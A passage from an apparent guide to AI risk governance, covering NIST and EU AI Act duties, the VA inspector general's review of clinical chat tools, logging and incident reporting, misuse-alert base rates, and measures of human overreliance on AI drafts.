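Some risks don't fit this form because nobody knows how to measure them, or nobody will pay to. For example, doctors who stop writing their own notes may lose the habit of thinking a case through on paper. The hospital can't easily measure this because the loss would take years to show, and the hospital never tested that skill before it introduced the tool.

In MS-1.1-009, NIST recommends that organisations track risks even when they cannot measure them, and document the reason, such as a technological limitation or a resource constraint. A technological limitation may disappear when someone invents a better test, so the entry should include a review date. A resource constraint is a budget decision, so whoever controls the budget should sign the entry.

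NIST also wants organisations to include unmeasured risks in "marginal risks", the extra risk of using the system compared with doing without it. If the record omits them, a board that compares the hours saved with the errors counted will treat the empty cell as a zero. A rough judgement in words, such as "probably small in the first year, unknown after that", is better than leaving the cell blank.

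The action applies to all generative AI risks, but its only tag is Information Integrity, so a hospital that searched the Profile for actions tagged Human-AI Configuration would miss it.

In MS-3.2-001, NIST advises organisations to establish processes for identifying risks that nobody has thought of yet, including consultation with outside AI actors, but it leaves the details open. The hospital could ask its doctors every month what the tool had done that surprised them, and compare their answers with those from other hospitals that use the same product. For each answer, it would either add an entry to the record or write down why it had not.

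### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Some deployers in the EU will also have to write an assessment of how a system could affect fundamental rights. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires this of public bodies, and of private organisations that provide public services, before they deploy a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The requirement also covers any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

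A public hospital that uses a recruitment system to rank nursing applicants would therefore need an assessment, but a car manufacturer using the same system would not, although a rejected applicant loses as much in either case. The drafting tool is probably not high-risk, so it would not need one.

The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, the period and frequency of use, which groups of people the use is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face. It also covers how the deployer will carry out human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer must update the assessment if any of this changes.

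A good risk record would already include much of this. The main addition is attention to affected groups. An organisation that writes a record for its own use tends to start with risks to itself, such as lawsuits or bad publicity, and may never ask whether the ranking tool marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups and independent experts, but leaves this optional.

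The deployer must also send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The article originally required the assessment to "complement" any data protection impact assessment the deployer had already made under privacy law (European Union, 2024). Since July 2026, the deployer may instead cross-refer to that document or copy in the relevant parts. The European Union also requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template that allows such cross-references. This avoids duplicate work, but the deployer may fill most of the form with text written for another purpose.

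Article 27 does not require deployers to measure any risk or set a limit for it. A deployer could state that a trained recruiter reviews every ranking, notify the authority, and never find out whether the recruiter ever changed one. Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027, along with the other Annex III rules.

### The Veterans Affairs chat tools

A large deployer can keep a detailed inventory and still miss a risk, as happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans. The department's 2025 inventory lists 367 uses of AI, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). VA classed 215 of them as high-impact, so OMB's minimum practices apply to those uses. For the high-impact uses in operation, VA tracks testing, impact assessments, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes and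 appeals.

Two general chat tools were outside that class. VA had built VA GPT and bought Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and it cleared both for use with patient information. A doctor could paste in the transcript of a visit with an instruction, or *prompt*, and copy the resulting note into the patient's record. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that the inventory describes VA GPT as helping with administrative tasks and lists more than 95,000 users.

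VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, so it had to test the tool before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users and provide extra human oversight. The chat tools could produce much the same note without any of these safeguards.

The Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the independent watchdog of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), began a review in October 2025 and published a warning before it had finished. Its memorandum of 15 January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), VA's health service, had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA's chief AI officer and the acting director of its three-person National AI Institute led the work on AI in health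 care through an informal collaboration. Their teams had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use. VA's press secretary replied that AI is only a support tool and that staff make the decisions about care, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*.

The inspectors published their full findings on 11 June in VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). They could not establish how many staff used the tools for clinical work because VA had no way to measure it. The best evidence came from an app that two employees had created for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising patient care and 6 for other purposes.

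This does not mean that 59% of all use was clinical, because people share prompts they think others will want, and staff might have used a shared prompt for a thousand notes or for none. Still, the sample shows that staff used the tools for clinical notes and taught one another how to do it, which no one would expect from the label "administrative". Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff used the tools. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a commentary, points out that this figure is not in the inspectors' report and probably comes from adding up the active users of two online discussion sites.

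VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines, and they stressed the individual user's responsibility. They had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This approach was consistent with VA's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (October 2025), which promised to expand access to general-purpose tools rapidly. VA OIG acknowledged that the approach also fit OMB's instruction to agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements.

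The inspectors called the comparison with a search engine flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool transforms its sources into new content. A doctor can check a search result by reading the linked source, but can't tell from a drafted note what the tool left out.

The leaders had an argument under OMB's definition of high-impact AI, which probably leaves out a tool that only writes up what a doctor has already decided. But the same argument would apply to the scribe, which VA had classed as high-impact. VA could point out that the scribe has only clinical uses, while much of what staff do with a chat tool is harmless. That would be a good reason to put the chat tool's clinical uses in a separate tier, but VA left the whole product out.

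The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used structured prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the sources. VA did not curate or evaluate the prompts its clinicians used. To indicate what could go wrong, the inspectors cited *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025), which studied AI-drafted clinical notes. Hallucinations appeared in 1.5% of the sentences in the drafts, and 44% of them were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about one major hallucination for every five notes of thirty sentences. The drafts also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. VA's rates could be higher or lower because its tools and prompts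 were different.

VA OIG found that the department had no way to identify records created with AI. If VA discovered that a popular prompt tended to leave out allergies, it could not find the notes that staff had written with that prompt. A search of the patient safety reporting system found no mention of AI, but staff who filed reports had no category for it. Tagging each note with the tool and model version when the doctor saves it would solve much of this problem, although a doctor who pastes in text from a chat window would have to add the tag herself.

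The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who heads VHA:

1. Review how staff currently use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible, who is responsible for oversight and how to reduce the risks, and outline a plan for putting this into practice.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should be adapted for chat tools in clinical use.
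3. Oversee the integration of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and ensure that staff learn to identify and report AI-related safety events.

VHA agreed with the second and third recommendations, agreed "in principle" with the first, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. A working group is to write guidance on testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, training, and penalties for staff who use the tools inappropriately. The penalties may work against the third recommendation, because a nurse who could be punished for using a chatbot has a reason not to mention it when she reports an error.

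After the January memorandum, VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The centre had asked for this category in 2025 but did not get a formal decision from the military health agency that shares the system.

Bureaucracy Times reported that the under secretary who signed VHA's response had resigned, effective July 2026, and that VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, before the full report came out. The working group still has the task, but VHA's published plan does not name an individual responsible for meeting the April 2027 date.

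## Monitoring use, misuse and incidents

The risk record describes how the hospital expects people to use its drafting tool. The hospital also needs evidence from everyday use to learn how people actually use the tool and to work out what went wrong when a patient is harmed. It usually can't recover this evidence later unless it has arranged to keep it.

### What to log

Suppose a nurse gives penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it because the signed note reads "no known allergies". The doctor may never have entered the allergy, the tool may have left it out after she entered it, or she may have accidentally deleted it after the tool included it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the signed note is the same in all three.

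To tell them apart, the hospital needs to log five things for every draft:

- the input, including any pasted documents and any standing instructions the hospital has given the tool
- the output, exactly as the doctor saw it
- the model version and settings, with the date and time
- the reviewer, and when she opened the draft
- the action taken, meaning whether she signed, edited or discarded the draft, with the final text

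If the allergy is in the input but not in the output, the tool dropped it and the doctor didn't notice. If it is in the output but not in the signed note, the doctor removed it.

Keeping only the input would not be enough. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that a generative model can give different answers to the same input. If the hospital ran the March input again in June, it might get a correct draft and wrongly conclude that the tool was not at fault.

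The hospital must also be able to link these items. The draft may be in the tool's log and the signed note in the patient record system, so both need a shared identifier. A doctor who copies text out of a chat window breaks that link, which is partly why the Department of Veterans Affairs could not find its AI-written notes. If a system can also take actions, such as booking a scan, the log should include each action and who approved it.

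A complete log can show that a doctor opened a draft at 14:02 and signed it at 14:03, but not whether she read it.

### What a deployer can see when the provider hosts the model

Most deployers use a model that runs on the provider's computers. The hospital can record what it sends and what comes back if the requests pass through its own systems or the product lets it export the records. It can't see whether the provider adds its own instructions to the doctor's input, retrieves extra documents or filters the answer, and any of these could explain a missing allergy.

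Providers also have incomplete information. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Developers often don't know how customers use a general model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it back.

What the hospital can reconstruct therefore depends largely on the contract. The contract should provide for an export of the logs, a version identifier with every output, and the provider's help after an incident. It should also specify how long the provider keeps its own logs. If the provider deletes them after one month and the hospital discovers the allergy error after two, the hospital will have only the evidence it saved itself.

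### What privacy and employment law let a deployer keep

These logs contain patients' health data and a detailed account of how each doctor works. The EU AI Act leaves data protection law in force, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. A possible future need is a poor justification for storing every draft indefinitely.

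One solution is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The hospital might keep the full text for six months, then delete it and keep only the version, times and outcome. It would keep the full text of any draft connected with an incident for longer. But some errors, such as a missed sign of cancer, take years to surface. For high-stakes uses, the hospital could store the original draft beside the signed note in the patient's record, if it can justify this under the rules for medical records.

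Deleting names from the log does not make it anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify users. In a small clinic, for example, anyone with the rota could tell who signed a note at 3 a.m.

Employment law matters because a log of reading times is also a record of staff performance. Under Article 2(11) of the AI Act, Member States may keep or adopt rules that protect workers better than the Act does, and collective agreements may also provide better protection. In Germany, for example, a private employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

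The hospital should agree with its staff in advance who can see individual logs and for what purpose. If managers use reading times to discipline doctors, doctors will learn to leave drafts open while they do something else, which would make the log useless for safety too.

### Monitoring duties under Article 26

EU law will require logging and monitoring for high-risk systems. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider for its *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. The Commission is to issue guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

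Tying the monitoring duty to the provider's instructions makes sense because the provider knows best which failures to expect, but it also means that poor instructions lead to inadequate monitoring. If the provider of a recruitment tool tells employers to watch for downtime but never mentions overreliance, an employer could plausibly comply without checking whether its recruiters ever disagree with the tool's rankings.

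Two situations require more than routine monitoring:

1. The deployer has reason to think that the system, even when used according to the instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.
2. The deployer has identified a serious incident. It must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

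The article requires deployers to suspend use only when they suspect a risk, but a serious incident will often give them reason to suspect one. An employer that finds its ranking tool marking down women must stop using it without waiting for the provider to confirm the fault. The employer therefore needs to have another way to process applications ready in advance.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, this duty covers only logs "under their control". A deployer whose provider holds all the logs may therefore have little to keep, which is another reason to address logs in the contract. Automatic logs may also omit the reviewer's decision, because the reviewer may make it in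 a different program.

Banks and insurers that follow the governance rules in EU financial services law count as meeting the monitoring duty. They keep the logs with their other regulatory documents. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. A *serious incident* is one in which an incident or malfunction of the system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

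- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests across several Member States. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

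The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) appeared that September, with gaps in several of its lists, and the Commission took comments until 7 November. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The draft is not binding and predates the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, but it is the best available indication of what the Commission expects.

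In the draft, "immediately" means that the deployer informs the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer may treat it as unreachable and must take over its reporting duties. For example, if a hospital realises on Wednesday that a system for sorting emergency patients may have contributed to a death, it must tell the provider by Thursday. If it has heard nothing by Friday, it must itself report to the authority, probably within ten days of that Wednesday. The hospital will have trouble meeting this timetable if its only contact at the provider is the sales department.

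The draft also interprets "indirectly" in a way that can cover harm from overreliance. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The system still counts as an indirect cause, even though the doctor contributed to the error. Another passage, however, excludes incidents that result from wrong, unexpected use and "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider might argue that a doctor who trusted the classification without examining the patient made such an error.

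That argument is weak for ordinary overreliance. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as misuse that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, and it is foreseeable that a busy doctor will trust a system that is usually right. The final guidance should settle this. Otherwise, providers could leave out the incidents that reveal most about human review.

For a high-risk system that is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and physical harm is reported under the rules for medical devices. This may apply to many of the hospital's most dangerous systems. The European Commission also counts only significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights as an infringement. A recruitment system that excludes applicants by gender or ethnicity would count, but a single unfair rejection probably would not.

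After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft counts software updates to the components involved and changes to log files as possible alterations. A deployer that has taken over the provider's duties would face the same restriction, so its first step after an incident should be to stop any automatic deletion of logs.

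Since July 2026, the AI Office has supervised most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Those providers send their incident reports to the AI Office, which then informs the authority in the provider's country. If a Spanish hospital has an incident with a system whose provider is established in Ireland, the Spanish authority may hear of it first, or only, from the hospital.

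Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a press report that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where in the EU those incidents had effects. The questions concern the companies' own practices, so a deployer cannot rely on them to reveal problems in its own clinic.

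### What NIST found about monitoring, and who should do it

In the United States, NIST has so far described the difficulties of monitoring more than it has prescribed a method. NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) is a report from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops included 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a larger consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by topic.

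They arrived at six categories of monitoring. For the hospital's drafting tool, each would answer a different question:

| Category | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the drafts as accurate as they were before the last model change? |
| Operational | Is the tool available and fast enough during clinics? |
| Human factors | How do doctors use the drafts, and how does that change over time? |
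| Security | Is anyone attacking the tool or misusing it? |
| Compliance | Does the hospital's use follow the law, the contract and its own rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | What does the tool do to patients and the profession as a whole? |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Human factors also covered a wider range of problems than any other category. Rao and colleagues infer that human-factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The organisers invited the experts to the two smaller workshops, worked from notes rather than recordings, and counted what people chose to talk about. The counts are a guide to what worries practitioners, but they don't show which monitoring methods work.

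The human-factors problems include too little research on how people and systems influence each other, poor knowledge of who the users are and what they intend, and little use of the usage data that systems already collect. Asking users directly is also difficult. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A hospital that relied on these surveys would therefore hear about slow or irritating drafts, but almost never about wrong drafts that doctors had believed.

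The listed problems do not mention overreliance. The closest is how to document changes in users' behaviour as they work with a system. NIST's later work on monitoring therefore has the same gap as the 2024 Profile.

The workshops reached no agreement on who should monitor. Participants asked who is responsible for monitoring, who must fix the problems it reveals, and how to reduce the burden on end users. The answer probably depends on who has the information. The provider is better placed to detect a fault that affects all its customers, while only the hospital can find out that doctors in one clinic sign notes without reading them. If the hospital leaves monitoring to the doctors, it relies on the people who missed an error to report it.

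### Illegal use, forbidden use and use that nobody assessed

An organisation that monitors for misuse needs different evidence and different responses for illegal use, lawful use that its policy forbids, and use in a domain that nobody assessed. In the last case, the user may have broken no rule, so it is a mistake to treat every unexpected use as an offence.

For illegal use, NIST's action MS-2.6-006 is to verify that a system properly handles queries that could lead to malicious or illegal activity, such as extortion, targeted impersonation or cyberattacks. The hospital, or its provider, can send the tool such queries and count how many it refuses. This works when the request reveals its purpose, but it would not catch the clerk who invents consultations for billing, because a request to write up a visit for back pain looks the same whether or not the visit took place. The hospital would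 catch him by comparing the notes with the appointment book.

The hospital needs an acceptable use policy before it can detect violations. GV-3.2-003 concerns such policies for generative AI, including criteria for the queries a system should refuse. Staff can follow a specific rule such as "Do not enter another employee's health information", and investigators can look for breaches of it. A general instruction such as "Use the tool responsibly" would be impossible to enforce.

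Under MS-2.8-001, organisations compile statistics on actual policy violations, take-down requests and intellectual property infringement. A count of violations is hard to interpret without the number of conversations checked and the method used. If the hospital finds 10 violations in January and 40 in February, staff may have become more careless, or the hospital may have started using a better detector. Participants in the NIST workshops said many organisations do not monitor for violations of terms of service.

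The nurse who asks the drafting tool for a drug dose may have found a use that nobody foresaw. NIST recommends a warning system to reveal such uses in MP-4.1-008. To build a simple one, the hospital could sort requests by topic each month and compare the topics with the uses in its risk record. If questions about doses appear, the hospital can test the tool for that purpose, block the questions or direct staff to a drug reference. In the EU, the hospital should also check whether a new use makes it the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

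Sorting requests by topic shows what people ask about, but much less about why they ask. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic built to analyse patterns in how people use its models, cannot definitively determine a user's intentions. A nurse who asks about a dose might be about to give the drug or studying for an exam. It is better to ask her before deciding how to respond.

### Staff use of unapproved tools

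None of this monitoring covers tools the hospital does not know about. Participants in the NIST workshops described staff who have an authorised tool but still use a personal account for some questions, sometimes on their own devices.

Breaking AI rules at work seems to be common. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of the employees surveyed admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting sensitive company information into public tools. This figure covers more than the use of unapproved tools. It is also self-reported, so the true share could be higher or lower, since some respondents may have hidden what they did and others may not have known their employer's rules.

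The hospital can detect some of this use from its network records, which show that a computer connected to a chatbot's website but usually not what the person typed. Software that inspects the text would reveal more, but it would expose private messages and could breach employment or privacy law. Neither method works when a doctor uses their own phone on mobile data.

Blocking chatbot websites may therefore lead staff to use them on their phones, where the hospital can't monitor it. A block is more likely to work if the approved tool is about as good as the one it replaces. Keeping the staff survey for the inventory anonymous and repeating it every few months will give the hospital at least a rough idea of how much use is missing from its logs.

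### Why most misuse alerts are false

When the hospital offers its staff a general chat tool, nobody can read every conversation, so the hospital may buy a detector that flags suspicious ones for a person to check. The detector's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its flags will be right, because that also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all conversations that are misuse.

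Suppose staff have 100,000 conversations and 0.1% of them are misuse. The detector flags 90% of the misuse (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate conversations.

| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations are misuse, or about 8%. In general,

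share of flags that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))].

Legitimate conversations outnumber misuse by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the misuse itself.

This makes triage, the sorting of flags by a person, slow and discouraging. Reviewing the 1,089 flagged conversations at five minutes each takes about 91 hours, 83 of them on legitimate use. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time. Reviewers who learn this from experience will probably start to skim and may miss some of the 90 real cases.

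Detecting all 100 cases of misuse would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When comparing products, the hospital should ask about the false alarm rate on ordinary clinical conversations, which contain plenty of legitimate talk of drugs, injuries and suicide.

It could also run a second check on the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. If that check were as accurate as the detector and made its errors independently, it would keep 81 real cases and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be real. But it would also discard nine real cases that the detector had caught. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two detectors that react to similar words tend to make the same mistakes.

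Reviewers should start with the flags that could involve the most harm. They should look at a possible threat to a patient within the hour, even if the detector's confidence is low, while the hospital might check only a sample of flags for minor policy breaches. The hospital should also hide the user's name until a reviewer confirms a problem. Up to 999 of these flags could concern staff who did nothing wrong, so the hospital should not discipline anyone on the basis of a flag alone.

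The ten cases that the detector missed are harder to find, because they are among 98,911 unflagged conversations. A random sample of a thousand would most likely contain none of them. To estimate the detector's sensitivity, the hospital has to plant realistic examples of misuse and count how many the detector flags.

### Recording incidents and near misses

Confirmed problems belong in an incident record. NIST suggests a minimum set of fields in GV-4.3-002: an identifier, a title, the person reporting, the system or source, the dates of the incident and the report, a description, the impacts, and the people affected. The hospital should add the model version, a link to the log entry, who reviewed the output, and whether that person noticed the error. Without these additions, the hospital could learn what went wrong for patients but not where the review failed.

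Under MG-4.3-002, organisations also record and track reported errors and *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a doctor might notice that a draft omits a penicillin allergy and correct it. EU law does not require the hospital to report this near miss, because Article 73 covers only serious incidents. The European Commission notes that the OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for potentially harmful events.

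Near misses are worth recording because they often have the same causes as harmful incidents and happen more frequently. If the tool omits allergies whenever a doctor enters them at the end of her findings, the hospital might discover this from a dozen corrected drafts before a patient is injured.

Near-miss reports also show the role of human review. Suppose the hospital records two harmful errors in one quarter and 18 that doctors caught. The next quarter, after it cuts the time doctors have to read the tool's output, it records two and three. A record of harm alone would show no change. The drop in near misses may mean that the tool is making fewer errors while doctors catch a smaller share of them, or that doctors have become too busy to file reports. Either would justify a closer look, though the reports can't give the true catch rate because they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

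A rise in near-miss reports may be good news if it means that staff are paying more attention, so the hospital should not set its departments a target for reducing them. A department could meet such a target by no longer reporting near misses. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to improve it.

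Staff also need to know where to send a report. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners were unsure whether to report odd model behaviour through the same channel as an ordinary security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants thought current monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. The hospital could accept all reports through its existing patient safety form and have a specialist sort them, so that nurses don't have to decide whether an error was clinical or technical.

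### What it means when nothing has gone wrong

When a hospital has no reported incidents, the tool may be safe or staff may not be reporting problems. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety because nobody knows how many outputs people checked properly. Reviewing a random sample of outputs gives better evidence because the hospital knows how many it examined, but even a sample with no problems proves less than people tend to assume.

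Suppose the hospital picks 300 drafts at random, has experts check each one thoroughly, and finds no harmful output. If the true rate of harmful output were 1%, the chance that all 300 drafts would be harmless is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

So a true rate of 1% is just about compatible with the result, by the usual standard of 95% confidence. By the *rule of three*, if there are no events in *n* independent cases, the upper limit for the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. A hospital that produces 50,000 notes a year could find no harmful drafts in a sample of 300 and still be producing as many as 500 a year. To bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand, it would need to find none in a sample of about 3,000.

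The limit applies only to the kinds of drafts that the hospital sampled. If only 30 of the 300 came from consultations with an interpreter, the upper limit for those consultations is nearly 10%, even though the hospital found no harm in them. If the provider replaced the model halfway through, only the later drafts count as evidence about the new version.

The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every harmful draft. If they recognise only 70%, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. An expert can miss an omission in a fluent draft for the same reasons as the doctor who signed the note, especially without a recording of the consultation to compare the draft with.

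## Measuring overreliance

When experts check a sample of drafts, the hospital learns how often its tool is wrong. It also needs to know what doctors do with the wrong drafts. The share of outputs people accept is the easiest figure to collect, but it is almost useless for this.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose two benefits offices each use an AI tool to draft 1,000 decisions on claims. In both offices, staff accept 980 drafts and change the other 20, so both have an *acceptance rate* of 98%. The tool made 20 errors in Office A and 100 in Office B.

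| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts that staff corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions that took effect | 0 | 80 |

The *residual error rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and still take effect after review. It is zero in Office A and 8% in Office B, where 80 claimants receive a wrong decision that a person has approved.

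The acceptance rate combines three other rates:

acceptance rate = 1 − [(error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false override rate)].

A manager can't work out the other three from the acceptance rate alone. An office whose staff changed 20 correct drafts and accepted every wrong one would also have a 98% acceptance rate.

Tracking the acceptance rate over time doesn't solve the problem. If the staff in Office B began to catch all 100 errors, their acceptance rate would fall to 90%, and a manager with a target for AI adoption would probably think something had gone wrong. If the rate then rose back to 98%, the tool might have improved or the staff might have stopped reading its output.

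### Answering before and after seeing the advice

To find out whether the AI changed someone's mind, researchers have the person answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that much of the older research on how people take advice from other people used a similar "judge" and "advisor" set-up.

The simplest measure from this test is the *switch fraction*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times a person switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times their initial answer differed from the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moved towards the AI's answer, as a fraction of the initial gap. If a doctor expects a patient to stay four days, the AI predicts eight, and she revises her estimate to six, she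 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

Neither measure accounts for whether the person or the AI was right. Switching to the AI's answer in 30 of 50 disagreements is good if the AI was right in those 30 cases and alarming if it was wrong.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two measures:

relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right)

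relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance, and low relative AI reliance indicates underuse. A deployer needs both numbers, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while someone who always ignores it has the opposite scores. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

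*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw an AI tool's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases in which they had been wrong and the tool was right, so relative AI reliance was 64.3%. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases in which they had been right and the tool was wrong, for a relative self-reliance of 64.6%.

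Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the study provided evidence about overreliance. The 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance runs from 51% to 78%. At the same rate, a hospital that tested its doctors on 100 cases would get evidence about overreliance from about seven of them.

Relative self-reliance also differs from the catch rate. A doctor who doesn't know the answer and accepts wrong advice lowers her catch rate but not her relative self-reliance, because she had no right answer to give up. If a hospital's doctors have a low catch rate but high relative self-reliance, they probably lack knowledge, and warning them against trusting the AI would do little good.

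Perfect scores are unrealistic because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, some AI errors follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, but others are random. If all the errors were random and undetectable, the most accurate policy would be to always follow the AI if it was better than the person on average, and never follow it if it was worse. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

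The test probably understates overreliance in ordinary work, where people often see the AI's answer first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. Asking doctors to answer first may therefore be a good way to work as well as a good test, and doctors can still benefit from the tool. In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested different ways of working with AI (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). According to a summary of the trial in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made better diagnoses than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

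### When the AI writes the first draft

This test doesn't work for the hospital's drafting tool. The doctor never writes her own note first, so the hospital can't calculate either fraction. If she signs a draft that omits an allergy, nobody can tell whether she deferred to the draft or never read it.

The hospital can learn some of what the doctor thought before she saw the draft by asking her, in a random sample of visits, to enter the drugs, the allergies and the main finding first. It could then see whether she changed her mind about those facts. But a doctor who has just typed "penicillin" is more likely to notice that it is missing from the draft, so she will probably catch more errors in these visits than in others.

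For all other visits, the hospital has to use indirect signs. The easiest to collect is how long a doctor takes to sign a draft. At 240 words a minute, a 280-word draft takes 70 seconds to read. A doctor who signs it after 15 seconds has almost certainly not read all of it, but one who signs after three minutes may have been on the phone. These times can therefore reveal some overreliance but can't rule it out.

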